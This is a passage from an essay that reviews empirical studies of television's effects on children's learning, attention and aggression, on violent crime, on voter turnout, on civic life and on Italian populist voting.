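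Each year of full cable coverage lowered young men's scores on the army's ability test by 0.0053 SD, or 0.08 IQ points, and lowered the share of men who finished high school by age 21 by 0.33 percentage points. Women finished high school at the same rate with or without cable, and they did not take the army's test. If the yearly effects add up, a boy with full coverage throughout his first 18 years would lose about 1.4 IQ points and be six percentage points less likely to finish high school by 21. Few boys had that much coverage, since the average was under three and a half years.

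The result for school completion is firmer than the one for ability. If cable had no effect, chance would produce an ability result this large about one time in fifteen. Hernæs and colleagues also compared brothers whose exposure differed because of their ages. They found a loss of the same size, but the margin of error was too wide to confirm or contradict the main result.

The researchers allowed for population density, and they still found lower completion rates for boys when they looked only at the ten largest municipalities. These checks were needed because companies laid cable where people lived close together, and boys in towns may have been falling behind for other reasons. The result for girls also supports the researchers' conclusion, because a general decline in the schools of cable towns would probably have affected both sexes.

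The average IQ of Norwegian conscripts fell by about 1.9 points over the period, and Hernæs and colleagues attribute only 0.24 points of that to cable television.

The new channels arrived in homes that already had NRK, so the study does not compare television with no television and cannot support the claim that television does harm whatever it shows. Its results fit better with Postman's concession that television was a different medium in countries without commercials. Norwegian television moved towards the American commercial model, and boys did slightly worse. Economists have also found weaker cognitive skills among Italian adults who had early access to commercial entertainment channels.

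But the amount of viewing changed along with the programmes. In surveys of children aged 9 to 18, boys with cable watched 11.5 minutes more a day than boys without it, and the difference for girls was almost 19 minutes. The Norwegian figures cannot separate the effect of lighter programmes from that of longer viewing.

### Sesame Street

*Sesame Street* began in November 1969 to prepare poor children for school, but about a third of Americans could not receive it. Most stations that carried it used UHF, a band of channels whose signals travelled less well, and only 54% of homes with television had a set that could receive UHF. Kearney and Levine (2016), in *Early Childhood Education by MOOC*, used these limits to estimate the share of homes in each county that could get the programme. They then compared children who had not yet started school in 1969 with slightly older ones, in counties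 with good and bad reception.

Having strong rather than weak television reception in a county raised the share of children in the right school grade for their age by 3.2 percentage points. About 20% of the sample were behind, so roughly 16% fewer children fell behind. The gain was 3.8 points for boys, and about 5.8 points in counties where two-thirds of adults had not finished high school. *Early Childhood Education by Television* (Kearney and Levine, 2019) again reports better school performance, particularly for boys.

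The benefit is hard to find later in life. Kearney and Levine found no change in how far the children went in school. Their estimated effects on employment and wages were positive but small, and they did not treat these as strong evidence. These results are consistent with the earlier gain, because children who repeat a grade often finish high school anyway.

These figures measure access to the programme, and Kearney acknowledged in the American Economic Association's *Learning from Sesame Street* (2019) that she and Levine did not know who had watched. Some children with access never watched it, so the effect on a regular viewer was probably larger.

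An early experiment did control who could watch. The Educational Testing Service first encouraged a random group of families to watch *Sesame Street*, but the comparison failed because so many of the other families watched it too. In the second year, its researchers went to Winston-Salem and Los Angeles, where many poor families could not receive the programme. They gave a random group of these families cable or a UHF converter and encouraged the children to watch. On a picture vocabulary test, these children gained 1.7 points while the others lost 3.7, a difference of 5.4 points, or 0.36 standard deviations.

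The experiment covered only a few hundred children, and a later group of critics pointed out that the encouragement itself may have helped by showing families that school skills mattered. Kearney and Levine's study avoids that problem because nobody encouraged whole counties to watch. The Heckman Equation, which promotes early education, warned in *Lessons from Sesame Street* against treating the programme as a substitute for preschool, because the study did not compare the two.

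The early doubts about whether *Sesame Street* affected later schoolwork now look too pessimistic, at least about whether children kept up with their grade. The results are also hard to reconcile with Winn's claim that the medium itself is harmful. But they don't show that an hour of *Sesame Street* is better than an hour without television, because children who couldn't get it may have been watching *Tom and Jerry* instead. Television's form could still do some harm that a good programme more than makes up for.

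### What the hour of viewing replaced

Television before the age of six did little or nothing to average scores in the United States, commercial channels lowered boys' results in Norway, and *Sesame Street* kept children from falling behind. Displacement, written as a sum, makes these findings easier to reconcile:

effect of an hour of viewing = what the child learns from it − what the child would have learned in the hour it replaced

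Suppose, using invented numbers, that a child learns two new words from an hour of cartoons, five from an hour of *Sesame Street*, one from an hour of playing alone and six from an hour of being read to. The same programme would then help a child who would otherwise have played alone and hold back one who would otherwise have been read to.

| | Replaces playing alone | Replaces being read to |
|---|---|---|
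| An hour of cartoons | +1 word | −4 words |
| An hour of *Sesame Street* | +4 words | −1 word |

Researchers in the 1950s measured what television actually replaced. In a 1959 study of two similar Canadian towns, only one of which had television, first-graders in the town with television watched for an hour and 40 minutes a day. Compared with first-graders in the other town, they spent:

- 35 fewer minutes listening to the radio
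- 33 fewer minutes playing
- 20 fewer minutes reading and watching films
- 13 fewer minutes sleeping

The time children took from other activities almost exactly matched the time they spent watching television. Much of it came from other entertainment, which helps explain why test scores barely changed. The shift still harmed some children, since sixth-graders in the town with television also did 15 fewer minutes of homework.

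Gentzkow and Shapiro tested the explanation more directly. If displacement matters, television should raise scores most among children whose parents seldom read to them. The Coleman Study had asked pupils how often someone read to them before they started school, and the economists used family characteristics to predict each child's answer. Among children predicted to have been read to least, each year of television raised scores by about 0.09 SD. Among those predicted to have been read to most, the estimate was slightly negative but statistically indistinguishable from zero. The decline in television's effect as predicted reading increased was statistically significant.

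This is good evidence for displacement, but it isn't conclusive. The economists used factors such as parents' education, race and the language spoken at home to predict how much children were read to, so the scale measures general advantage as much as reading. Children with less exposure to English might learn more from the same programme even if watching it replaced nothing useful.

Reduced reading is a plausible explanation for the losses in Norway, but it is less well tested there. Boys with cable read for 5.4 fewer minutes a day than boys without it, while girls with cable read as much as other girls. This fits the losses, which appeared only among boys. But these figures compare families with and without cable, who may have differed in other ways. The reading time of Norwegian males aged 16 to 24 fell from 39 minutes a day in 1980 to 10 in 2000, as part of a longer decline in leisure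 reading. Hernæs and colleagues offer this explanation as a hypothesis and note that boys may simply be more sensitive to changes in their surroundings.

None of these studies measured what children would otherwise have been doing while they watched *Sesame Street*. Only 9% of American three-year-olds and 19% of four-year-olds attended preschool in 1970, so the programme seldom replaced preschool. The larger gains in poorer counties are also consistent with the idea that television's effect depends on what it replaces. But the producers designed the programme for poor children, and it may have helped them most because that design worked.

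The displacement explanation can also fit any result if researchers are free to guess afterwards what the children would have done instead of watching television. It can be tested properly only if someone first measures what children do without television, or at least predicts which children will do worse, as Gentzkow and Shapiro did.

Winn was right to ask what television pushes out of a child's life, but she was too quick to assume that it was usually something better. Her warning fits some families more than others. The estimates leaned towards harm for children whose parents read to them, and the parents who bought her book were probably more likely than most to do so. In their 2006 paper, Gentzkow and Shapiro found that each preschool year of television lowered white pupils' general knowledge scores by about 0.09 standard deviations, a statistically significant loss. One such result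 among many subgroups could be chance, but it is a reason not to assume that the average effect applies to every child.

Test scores also don't measure everything the critics feared. Postman thought television would make children unwilling to read, even if they could. Gentzkow and Shapiro found no loss of homework time among pupils exposed to more television before starting school, but these pupils read slightly fewer books over the summer. The difference in reading was on the edge of statistical significance and is weak evidence for Postman's view.

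### Attention

The fear that television shortens children's attention span is closer to a claim about the medium, because it often rests on how programmes use cuts and movement to hold a child's attention. *Early television exposure and subsequent attentional problems in children* (Christakis et al., 2004) gave it early support, using an American survey that recorded how much television about 1,300 children watched at ages one and three, and whether they had attention problems at seven. Each extra daily hour was associated with 9% higher odds of attention problems. Since one child in ten had them, that would mean a rise from 10% to about 10.8%.

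The researchers suggested that limiting early viewing might be justified, but their study could not show that television caused the problems. Parents may turn on the television more often for a restless toddler, or a stressful home may lead to both more viewing and worse attention. *A Review of Evidence on the Role of Digital Technology* notes that several later studies did not find the link at moderate levels of viewing.

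McBee, Brand and Dixon (2021), in *Challenging the Link Between Early Childhood Television Exposure and Later Attention Problems*, reanalysed the same survey. Analysing such data requires many choices, such as which family characteristics to allow for and how bad a child's attention must be to count as a problem. McBee and colleagues ran 848 versions of the analysis, varying these choices. Only 166 (19.6%) produced a statistically significant link, and most of those relied on questionable choices.

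The 848 tests produced more significant results than chance normally would if the tests were independent, but they were not, because they all used the same children. McBee and colleagues concluded that the data do not provide compelling evidence of harm. This removes much of the support for the original warning, though it doesn't prove that early viewing is safe.

More recent work has not ruled out harm from heavy viewing. In *The effects of tv/video viewing hours on later ADHD symptoms*, Murray, Casey and colleagues (2025) used a large British survey of children born around 2000 to compare viewing at age three with parents' reports of inattention and hyperactivity at five. They weighted the sample so that heavy and light viewers were similar in family income, early temperament and other respects.

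On a scale from 0 to 10, where higher scores were worse, children who watched television for more than three hours a day scored 0.35 points higher than those who watched for one to three hours. Children who watched for up to an hour did no better than this middle group. Those who watched none scored more than a point higher than the middle group, so if viewing explained these differences, watching no television would appear about three times as harmful as watching more than three hours a day.

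Murray and colleagues checked this odd result by running the same analysis on kindness and helpfulness, which they did not expect viewing time to affect much. The children who watched nothing stood out there too. Their families, fewer than 150 in the survey, were probably unusual in ways the researchers had not measured. The result for heavy viewers may be more trustworthy, but it is small and relies on parents' reports of both viewing and behaviour.

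Murray and colleagues also summarise recent reviews of screens and attention. Most studies that follow preschoolers over time find that those with more screen time have more attention problems later, but the link can disappear once researchers account for the problems a child already had. A review of 28 studies of gaming and social media concluded that media use and attention problems probably influence each other. Murray and colleagues therefore call for trials that reduce viewing among the preschoolers who watch the most.

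## Whether television violence made viewers violent

The claim that violent programmes make viewers violent is about television's content, so it could be true even if television's form does no harm. Doctors, psychologists and government committees argued for it more forcefully than Winn, Mander or Postman did, and by the early 1990s researchers had tested it in more than two hundred studies.

### The official case

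Congress held its first hearings on television and violence in 1952, when fewer than a quarter of American households had a set. In 1972 *Television and Growing Up*, a report by the Surgeon General's Scientific Advisory Committee, found a "preliminary and tentative indication" that violent television causes aggression, but only in some children who were already inclined to it. The committee thought the effect on violence in society was small compared with that of other causes, such as parents' attitudes.

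The television industry had some influence over who served on the committee. The Surgeon General let broadcasters object to candidates, and they objected to seven. Two of the twelve members worked for NBC and CBS. The committee itself called this way of choosing members a serious error.

Later statements were much firmer. In 1982 the National Institute of Mental Health reported that most researchers agreed television violence "does lead to aggressive behavior" in children and teenagers who watch it. Two years later an Attorney General's task force called the evidence nearly "overwhelming", according to the Senate Subcommittee on Juvenile Justice's *Media Violence* (1985). The Los Angeles Times' *Doctors Warn of Hazards of TV Viewing by Children* reported that an American Academy of Pediatrics task force had found that repeated exposure makes children prone to violence. Orben quotes a 1989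 editorial in the journal *Pediatrics* that told doctors not to play down television's effects just because the literature lacked "straightforward, statistically validated research".

The Surgeon General's committee was cautious in its 1972 findings, but public discussion soon left that caution out. A presenter on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *TV Violence* told viewers that the committee had reached "the same conclusion" as a commission that had blamed television three years earlier.

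### Centerwall's comparison of countries

The physician Brandon Centerwall made the boldest claim. In *Television and Violence* (1992), he wrote that the official inquiries had left open whether aggressive children become violent adults. He tried to answer that question with a natural experiment. South Africa's government had forbidden television until 1975 because its Afrikaner leaders feared that British and American programmes would favour English speakers.

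Centerwall compared homicide among white South Africans with homicide among white Americans and among all Canadians, 97% of whom were white in 1951. He gave the results in The Public Interest (1993):

| | Television | Change in homicide rate, 1945–1974 |
|---|---|---|
| United States (whites) | From the 1940s and 1950s | +93% |
| Canada | From the 1950s | +92% |
| South Africa (whites) | None until 1975 | −7% |

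The American and Canadian homicide rates doubled ten to fifteen years after television arrived. Centerwall thought the delay occurred because television mainly affects young children, who would need about that long to reach the age at which people commit murder. He found the same pattern within the United States. Homicide rose first in the regions that got television first, and it rose among whites about four years before it rose among minorities, who had bought sets about five years after whites did.

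He considered and rejected other explanations, including economic growth, civil unrest, alcohol, guns and the age of the population. Civil unrest could not explain the American rise, for example, because Canada had a similar rise without similar unrest. He concluded that if nobody had invented television, the United States would have 10,000 fewer homicides, 70,000 fewer rapes and 700,000 fewer injurious assaults each year, and half as much violent crime overall.

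Other researchers usually found that television had only a small effect on aggression. Centerwall answered that a small change in the average can greatly change how many people are at the extremes. In the mid-1950s, about one American in 20,000 committed murder each year. If aggression follows a bell curve and murderers are the most aggressive people, they are at least 3.9 standard deviations above the average. If television made everyone 0.2 standard deviations more aggressive, 8% of people would move from below the old average to above it, and the share beyond the murder threshold would rise from one in 20,000 to about one in 9,000.

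The arithmetic is right, but nobody knows whether murder is an extreme form of ordinary aggression, or whether television affects everyone equally. The 1972 committee thought its effects differed from person to person. Anderson, Berkowitz and colleagues are confident that media violence does harm, but in *Influence of Media Violence on Youth* (2003) they also found larger effects on mild aggression than on severe.

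Centerwall's comparison of countries has other weaknesses. It covers only three, and white South Africans under apartheid differed from North Americans in much more than their lack of television. Their homicide rate rose after 1975, which fits Centerwall's theory, but *A Review of Research on the Impact of Violence in Entertainment Media*, prepared for the Federal Trade Commission in 2000, cites critics who objected that he had ignored the social changes of those years. He also measured the arrival of television as a whole, so his figures cannot separate the effects of violent drama from those of violent news or long hours of viewing.

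*Television Violence* says that American violence peaked in the early 1990s before "plummeting". FBI figures show that the homicide rate fell from 9.8 per 100,000 people in 1991 to 5.5 in 2000. The young adults of the late 1990s had grown up in the 1980s, when television sets were on for longer each day than in the 1970s. If childhood viewing accounted for half of all violent crime, the rate should have stayed high.

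If other causes can cut homicide by nearly half within ten years, they could also have caused much of the earlier rise. Television may still have raised crime permanently before something else brought it down, as a defender of Centerwall could reply. Jensen (2001), in *Invention of Television as a Cause of Homicide*, tested these explanations by analysing several possible causes together. The link between television and American homicide disappeared, while family breakdown and alcohol use remained closely linked to homicide. The results for Canada and South Africa were similar.

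Centerwall's estimate still appears in some places despite these objections. An illustration in Macmillan's *Thinking Critically About*, part of a psychology textbook, shows the arrival of television beside a gravestone and a doubling of homicide.

### Aggression in the laboratory

Most researchers measured aggression much milder than homicide. In a typical experiment, they randomly assigned children to watch either a violent film or a neutral one, then counted how often each child hit a Bobo doll, a large inflatable figure. Because the assignment was random, the films probably caused any clear difference between the groups.

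Most experiments that show people a violent film find more aggression afterward. *The Effects of Television Violence on Antisocial Behavior* (Paik and Comstock, 1994) combined 217 studies of all types and found an average correlation of 0.31, where 0 means no link and 1 means a perfect one. The correlation was higher in experiments than in surveys. In a survey, a correlation of 0.31 would mean that people who watch one standard deviation more violence than average are about 0.31 standard deviations more aggressive than average.

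The psychologist Jonathan Freedman offered two other explanations for the experiments' results. A violent film is more exciting than a quiet one, and excited children may do everything more forcefully. Children may also guess what the researcher wants, since an adult who shows them a film of people hitting each other and then leads them to a doll has strongly hinted that they should hit it. The 1972 committee's evidence gives the first explanation some support. In some experiments, non-violent films also excited children, who then behaved helpfully or aggressively depending on what the researchers gave them to do.

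Neither objection applies well to imitation, which is easy to see outside the laboratory. Mary Ann Banta, who taught three- to six-year-olds in Washington, told the Senate subcommittee in 1984 that her pupils used to build neat roads for their toy cars. After *The Dukes of Hazzard*, a series full of car chases, they stopped building roads and sent the cars flying through the air. She also described children who saw a programme about how film-makers create monsters and then happily made their own.

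The claim that violent films can make children more aggressive for a short time was fair in 1972 and still is. But a child who hits a doll hurts nobody and risks no retaliation, so experiments with dolls provide little evidence about fights and almost none about crime.

### Aggressive behaviour over years

To study lasting effects, researchers have to follow the same people as they grow up. Huesmann, Moise-Titus and colleagues (2003) did this in *Longitudinal Relations Between Children's Exposure to TV Violence...*, a study of aggression in young adults. The researchers asked children aged six to ten in the Chicago area about the violent programmes they watched, and interviewed 329 of them about fifteen years later. The correlation between childhood viewing and adult aggression was 0.21 for men and 0.19 for women. The link remained after the researchers allowed for social class, intellectual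 ability and several aspects of parenting.

A correlation of 0.2 accounts for only about 4% of the differences in aggression between people. Some of that link may also come from aggressive children choosing violent programmes. Huesmann and an earlier collaborator, Leonard Eron, surveyed children in five countries and concluded that violent programmes make children more aggressive and that aggressive children seek out more violent programmes.

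*Television viewing and aggressive behavior during adolescence and adulthood* (2002) followed 707 people over 17 years and again found a link between viewing and aggression after allowing for earlier aggression, neglect, family income and neighbourhood violence. But it measured hours of viewing regardless of the programme, so it is weak evidence about violent programmes in particular.

The networks paid for studies, with mixed results. CBS commissioned William Belson to question 1,565 teenage boys in London. Boys who had watched more television violence than average committed serious violence at a rate 49% higher than the others, though Belson relied on the boys' own accounts. Ronald Milavsky, an NBC vice president, led a team that observed about 2,400 schoolchildren for up to three years. The link between television violence and aggression became small and statistically insignificant once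 the team allowed for family background and earlier aggression. Centerwall wrote that every independent investigator who examined the NBC data found an increase in aggression of about 5%. Huesmann thought the results were consistent with harm but not strong evidence of it.

Towns that got television late offer a better test. The psychologist Tannis Williams and her colleagues studied aggression as well as learning in Notel, which got television in 1973. They watched 45 young schoolchildren in Notel and two comparison towns before Notel got television, and again two years later. Physical aggression rose by 160% among the Notel children and did not change in the other towns. Different observers counted the aggressive acts the second time, and none of them knew why the researchers were interested in aggression.

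That increase is very large, but it comes from perhaps fifteen children. One comparison town received only Canada's public channel, while the other also received more violent American channels, yet their children were equally aggressive. In those towns, the amount of television a child watched at the start did not predict the child's aggression two years later. If television made the Notel children more aggressive, violent programmes may not have been the reason.

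Another Canadian study followed 49 boys in two Indian communities in northern Manitoba. Aggression rose in the first community after it got television in 1973, but rose in the second only after television arrived there in 1977. *Broadcast Television Effects in a Remote Community* (Charlton, Gunter and Hannan, 2002) reports a different result from St Helena, a remote British island in the South Atlantic that got broadcast television in 1995. Researchers filmed young children in school playgrounds before and after, and found no general rise in antisocial behaviour. Adults on the island kept a close watch on children, which may have prevented any harm. The three studies suggest that television's effect on aggression depends heavily on where children live.

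### The dispute over the size of the effect

Researchers who agree on what individual studies found still disagree about the average effect. One reason is publication bias. Journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect than studies that find none, which makes the average of the published studies too high even if each was conducted honestly.

Ferguson and Kilburn (2009), in *The Public Health Risks of Media Violence*, corrected for this bias and estimated a correlation of only 0.08, which would account for less than 1% of the differences in aggression. They concluded that the research does not support calling media violence a danger to public health. Their opponents think such corrections, and strict rules about which studies to include, can remove a real effect along with the bias.

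Most of the later argument has been about video games. Mathur and VanderWeele (2019), in *Finding Common Ground in Meta-Analysis "Wars" on Violent Video Games*, reexamined three reviews whose conclusions seemed to differ. In all three, violent games increased aggression in most settings, but almost always by very little. This finding is about games rather than television, but it suggests that the two sides disagree less about the numbers than about whether such a small effect matters.

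Both sides have made poor arguments. A critic in HuffPost (2016) pointed out that the American Academy of Pediatrics had once cited 3,500 studies of media violence when only a couple of hundred existed. The academy's *Where We Stand*, a page for parents, says research "proves" that virtual violence makes children more likely to use real violence. Freedman overstated the opposite case. Discover's *Works in Progress* quotes his view that most of the research shows no negative effects, which is hard to reconcile with the experiments.

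In the 1980s, the doctors reasonably claimed that violent television makes some children slightly more aggressive over the years. That is still plausible, but the effect is probably smaller than they thought, and the evidence never proved it.

### Violent crime

In *Impact of the Introduction of Television on Crime in the United States*, published ten years before Centerwall's article, Hennigan, Del Rosario and colleagues (1982) used the freeze on television licences to compare crime in places that already had television with crime in places that had to wait for it.

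Larceny (thefts such as shoplifting) consistently rose when television arrived, but violent crime did not. Hennigan and colleagues suggested that poorer viewers had seen how much richer people owned and felt deprived. If so, television affected crime through the comfortable lives it showed rather than the violence. Their study does not refute Centerwall, because they looked for changes soon after television arrived, while he expected the effect to take ten to fifteen years.

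Violent films let economists measure the immediate effect much more precisely. *Does Movie Violence Increase Violent Crime?* (Dahl and DellaVigna, 2008) compared daily cinema audiences from 1995 to 2004 with assaults reported to the police. The weekend audience for strongly violent films such as *Hannibal* ranged from almost nobody to 12 million Americans. The economists allowed for the season, the weather and nights when many people stayed in to watch television.

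Dahl and DellaVigna found that assaults fell when more people went to violent films. For every million people who saw a strongly violent film, violent crime fell by 1.3% between 6 p.m. and midnight and by 1.9% between midnight and 6 a.m. Films without violence made no statistically significant difference. They estimated that violent films prevented about 1,000 assaults on an average weekend. They found no increase in violence over the next three weeks, so the films had not merely postponed it.

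The explanation is displacement:

effect of a violent film = assaults its viewers commit that night − assaults they would have committed on a different night out

Young men commit a large share of violent crime and especially like violent films. While they were in the cinema they weren't fighting, and they weren't drinking either, because the cinemas did not serve alcohol. Assaults involving alcohol or drugs fell more than other assaults.

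This result does not contradict the laboratory experiments, which compare watching a violent film with watching a quiet one, not with spending the night in a bar. Dahl and DellaVigna found indirect signs that strongly violent films excite their viewers. Such films should attract the most violent people and so prevent the most crime, yet after midnight they reduced crime slightly less than mildly violent films did. The seminar paper *Advertising, Movies and Crime* reports that violent crime rose with violent films in some local markets and fell in others.

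Dahl and DellaVigna could not test whether years of violent television turn children into violent adults, so the long-term claim about crime depends mostly on Centerwall and on studies that follow children as they grow up. It was reasonable for Centerwall to suggest in 1992 that television raised the homicide rate, because crime was still near its peak and Jensen had not yet done his analysis. But his evidence did not justify an estimate of 10,000 deaths a year, and the fall in crime has made that figure very hard to believe. A much smaller effect on crime is still possible, but none of these studies can show its size.

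## Whether television damaged politics and community life

Postman's complaint that television had turned public discussion into "dangerous nonsense" is harder to test than a claim about crime, because no one records how much of public discussion is nonsense. But if he was right, television should have had some effects that can be measured. Citizens who get their political news from an entertaining medium should know less about politics, and perhaps vote less. If they stay at home to watch, they should join fewer associations. Politicians with simple messages should do better where people have watched a lot of light entertainment.

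Economists and political scientists have looked for each of these changes, but their results cannot settle Postman's whole argument, because a country can have high voter turnout even if its political debates are foolish.

### Voting and political knowledge

Early observers expected television to help democracy, and one predicted an "infinite broadening of the democratic process". Instead, American turnout fell, most steeply between 1960 and 1974. In *Television and Voter Turnout*, Gentzkow (2006) tested whether television caused the decline. He used the same accident of timing as in his work with Shapiro on test scores. A wartime ban on new stations, followed by the licence freeze, gave some places television more than ten years before others. City stations also reached small rural counties nearby, so he could compare these with similar counties that happened to lie further from an early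 station.

Gentzkow followed votes for Congress in about 3,000 counties from 1940 to 1972. In midterm elections, each year of television lowered turnout by about 0.2 percentage points, or two points a decade. In presidential years, the estimated effect was a third as large and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Gentzkow's preferred estimate is that by 1970 television had lowered turnout outside the South by 5.6 percentage points in midterm elections and 3.1 points in presidential ones. That would be about half of the midterm decline since the 1950s and a quarter of the presidential decline. Other versions of the calculation put the midterm drop between 4.1 and 9.5 points, and Gentzkow advises a great deal of caution about the size of the effect.

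He thinks television lowered turnout by drawing people away from newspapers and radio, which carried more political news. Until 1963 the evening news on NBC and CBS lasted fifteen minutes. Local stations usually scheduled half an hour of news, but sport and weather took up twenty minutes of it. Between 1950 and 1955, the average household's radio listening fell from four hours a day to just over two.

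Gentzkow also used a survey from the 1952 election to look for a loss of political knowledge. People in counties with television were about 11 percentage points less likely than similar people elsewhere to have read about the campaign in a newspaper, and 28 points less likely to have heard about it on the radio. Intending voters in those counties were 25 points less likely to name a candidate for the House of Representatives. Only 26% of all intending voters could name one, so the 25-point effect is hard to take literally. The survey also covered only one point in time, so Gentzkow could not rule out unmeasured differences between counties with and without television.

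The differences between types of election are more convincing. A television station that serves many congressional districts can't cover every race. Gentzkow found that television lowered midterm turnout more in markets with more districts, while the number of districts made no difference in presidential years. He also cites a study of a 1992 newspaper strike in Pittsburgh. Residents who had lost their paper but still had television knew less about the House race than people in a nearby county, but just as much about the presidential race.

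These findings support Postman's preference for print, but for a more ordinary reason than the one he gave. Voters lost local news, which early television hardly carried. The figures provide no evidence that moving pictures had made voters worse at following an argument.

Television's form may still have mattered in one respect. Another economist found that radio raised turnout in elections for governor during the 1930s. Gentzkow suggests that radio hurt newspapers less than television did because people can listen and read at the same time, although radio also carried more politics.

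Television cannot explain much of what happened to voter turnout after 1972. When researchers count only people who are eligible to vote, the downward trend ends that year, even though households kept their sets on for longer afterward. The decline that best fits Postman's case had ended more than ten years before he published *Amusing Ourselves to Death*.

### Clubs, neighbours and trust

Americans also joined fewer associations in the late twentieth century, from parent-teacher groups to bowling leagues. In *The Strange Disappearance of Civic America*, the Harvard political scientist Putnam (1996) presented this decline as a detective story with many possible causes, and he expanded the argument in his book *Bowling Alone* (2000). He said the country was losing *social capital*, meaning the networks, shared habits and trust that help people work together.

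Putnam's main clue was a difference between generations. With education held constant, Americans born in the early 1920s belonged to about 1.9 associations each, while those born in the late 1960s belonged to 1.1. At least half of the older group trusted other people, compared with a quarter of the younger group. Putnam found almost no sign that people became more active or trusting as they aged, so he looked for a difference in how the generations had grown up. Television fitted this pattern because the share of homes with a set rose from about 10% in 1950 to 90% in 1959.

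Other explanations for the decline of community life fitted the evidence less well. Americans moved house slightly less often in the 1990s than in the 1950s, so mobility could not have broken up their communities. People who worked long hours watched less television than others but spent as much time on organisations, which suggests that overwork was not the cause either.

Putnam also compared people with similar schooling. Those who read newspapers more than average and watched television less belonged to 76% more organisations than those who read less and watched more. He first suggested that television might account for a quarter to a half of the fall in social capital. In *Bowling Alone* he attributed about a quarter of it to electronic entertainment.

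This comparison is weak evidence of cause. People who have few friends or dislike meetings may watch more television because they have nothing else to do in the evening. For evidence of cause, Putnam relied on the Canadian study of Notel, a town where people of all ages took less part in community activities after television arrived.

The sociologist Michael Schudson disputed Putnam's timing in an exchange that The American Prospect (2001) later put online. By Putnam's own figures, the decline began with people born in the early 1930s. Most of them had left their parents' homes by 1954, the first year that more than half of American households had a television. Schudson allowed that television might have influenced them as young adults, but that is a different theory from one about growing up with it.

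He also doubted that civic life had declined as much as Putnam thought. In one pair of surveys, the share of Americans who had worked with others on a local problem rose from 30% in 1967 to 34% in 1987. A man who left the YMCA for a commercial gym would drop out of Putnam's figures even if he had only gone to the YMCA to exercise. The generation Putnam admired had lived through a world war that nearly everyone supported. Turnout in the presidential elections of 1920 and 1924 was only 49%, so the high civic participation of the middle of the century may have been the exception.

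Putnam agreed in The American Prospect that this generation was special and that civic engagement had risen and fallen before. He later told CommonWealth Beacon that his critics had shown him ways people connect that he had missed, such as Alcoholics Anonymous and the sidelines of children's soccer games. But after collecting more data, he concluded that he had underestimated the decline. This conclusion addresses doubts about the decline better than doubts about television's part in it.

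Other researchers examined what people watched, which should hardly matter if television by its nature kept people apart. Shah (1998), in *Civic Engagement, Interpersonal Trust, and Television Use*, used a 1995 survey of 3,613 Americans and found that television's link with civic engagement and trust depended on the genre. He also describes two earlier studies with similar results. The political scientist Pippa Norris had found that people who watched a lot of television took less part in politics, but people who watched the news took more. Another team had found that viewers of cheerful comedies such as *Friends* were more trusting than other people.

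In *Tuned Out Voters?*, Norris (2002) later reported that following the 2000 presidential campaign in the media, including television news, strengthened civic engagement. Yet people who care about politics choose to watch the news, and trusting people may enjoy comedies about friendship. The surveys give good reason to doubt that all viewing is alike, but they are no better than Putnam's at separating cause from effect.

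### Television and radio in Javanese villages

A stronger test of Putnam's theory comes from Indonesia. Olken (2009), in *Do Television and Radio Destroy Social Capital?*, studied about 600 villages in East and Central Java, where mountains block the signal to some places but not to others nearby. Villagers could receive five channels on average. With each additional channel, they spent about seven more minutes a day watching television. They also spent about seven more minutes listening to the radio, because places with good television reception tended to have good radio reception too.

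Each extra channel also reduced the number of social groups in a village by about 7%, from an average of 179. The losses were largest among groups tied to village life, such as school committees, neighbourhood associations and volunteers who maintained public works. Groups that pool members' savings fell by about 14%, while attendance at religious groups did not fall. Villagers did not make up for the lost meetings by visiting friends more often.

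Lost time explains only part of this. Fourteen extra minutes of viewing and listening a day adds up to 21 hours over three months, but the average adult attended only about one fewer meeting in that period. Most of the extra viewing and listening must therefore have replaced other activities or gone on in the background.

About 25% of villagers said that people in general could be trusted, and each extra channel lowered that share by nearly four percentage points. Trust in people from the same neighbourhood hardly changed. Olken concludes that television and radio changed people's attitudes as well as taking up their time.

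Putnam had argued in earlier work that places with less social capital are worse governed. Olken could test this because every village was building a road with public money. Survey workers sat in on the planning and spending meetings, and engineers later dug samples out of the finished roads to estimate their actual cost. Each extra television channel lowered attendance at the meetings by about 3%. But just as many people spoke, the meetings were just as likely to take serious action over a problem, and no more money went missing.

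Olken used national surveys from before and after private television spread across Indonesia in the 1990s to check its effect on participation in social organisations. Each new channel lowered the chance that a person took part in any such organisation over three months by 2.4 percentage points. Putnam was probably right that television can draw people away from clubs and meetings, but lower participation did not make local government more corrupt in the villages Olken studied.

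Olken could not separate the effects of television from those of radio, or the effects of news on the new channels from those of their soap operas and films. Nearly everyone in the Javanese villages he studied already watched some television, so he was comparing more viewing with less.

### Berlusconi's channels in Italy

*The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, 2019) tests the effect of entertainment programmes in particular, using the Italian commercial network Mediaset, owned by the businessman Silvio Berlusconi. Italian law had allowed private stations since 1976, but only local ones. Berlusconi got round this by having local stations broadcast the same programmes at the same time. In 1984 judges ordered his transmitters confiscated, but the government of his political ally Bettino Craxi issued a decree that let him continue. Mediaset reached about half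 of the population in 1985 and 98% by the end of 1990.

Durante and colleagues used newspaper listings from 1983 to 1987 to compare Mediaset's schedule with that of RAI, the state broadcaster. Light entertainment made up 63% of Mediaset's airtime and films another 27%. RAI gave 34% of its time to news and 22% to educational programmes. People who watched Berlusconi's channels in 1985 were not watching party propaganda, because Mediaset had no news bulletins until 1991 and he did not found his party, Forza Italia, until December 1993.

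The economists then looked for places that had received Mediaset early by chance:

1. They obtained the position and power of all 1,710 transmitters that Mediaset used in 1985 and calculated the strength of the signal in each municipality.
2. They calculated how strong the signal would have been if Italy were flat.
3. They compared municipalities within the same small area and allowed for this flat-land signal, so that most of the remaining difference came from hills that happened to stand in the way.

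Differences in signal that remained after these steps did not predict how people voted in the five national elections before Berlusconi entered politics, which suggests that the method worked. But in 1994, a signal one standard deviation stronger raised Forza Italia's share of the vote by 0.85 percentage points. The effect stayed between 0.7 and 1.0 points through five elections, the last in 2008. It was about as large in towns of under 10,000 people, which broadcasters and politicians had little reason to target.

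In 2013 the effect on Forza Italia disappeared. Places with early access to Mediaset instead gave about 0.5 percentage points more to the Five Star Movement, a new populist party with quite different policies. In surveys, people from these places were more likely to agree that politicians only want your vote, but no more likely to agree that abortion should be more difficult. This suggests that Mediaset made people more receptive to populism rather than more conservative.

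The one-point effect is small, but it comes from only about three extra years of Mediaset, since the network soon reached everyone. If each year added the same amount, Forza Italia would have won about 1.5 points less in 1994 without any entertainment television in the 1980s. Durante and colleagues estimate that early access brought Berlusconi's coalition 18 seats that year, assuming those votes would otherwise have gone to its main rival.

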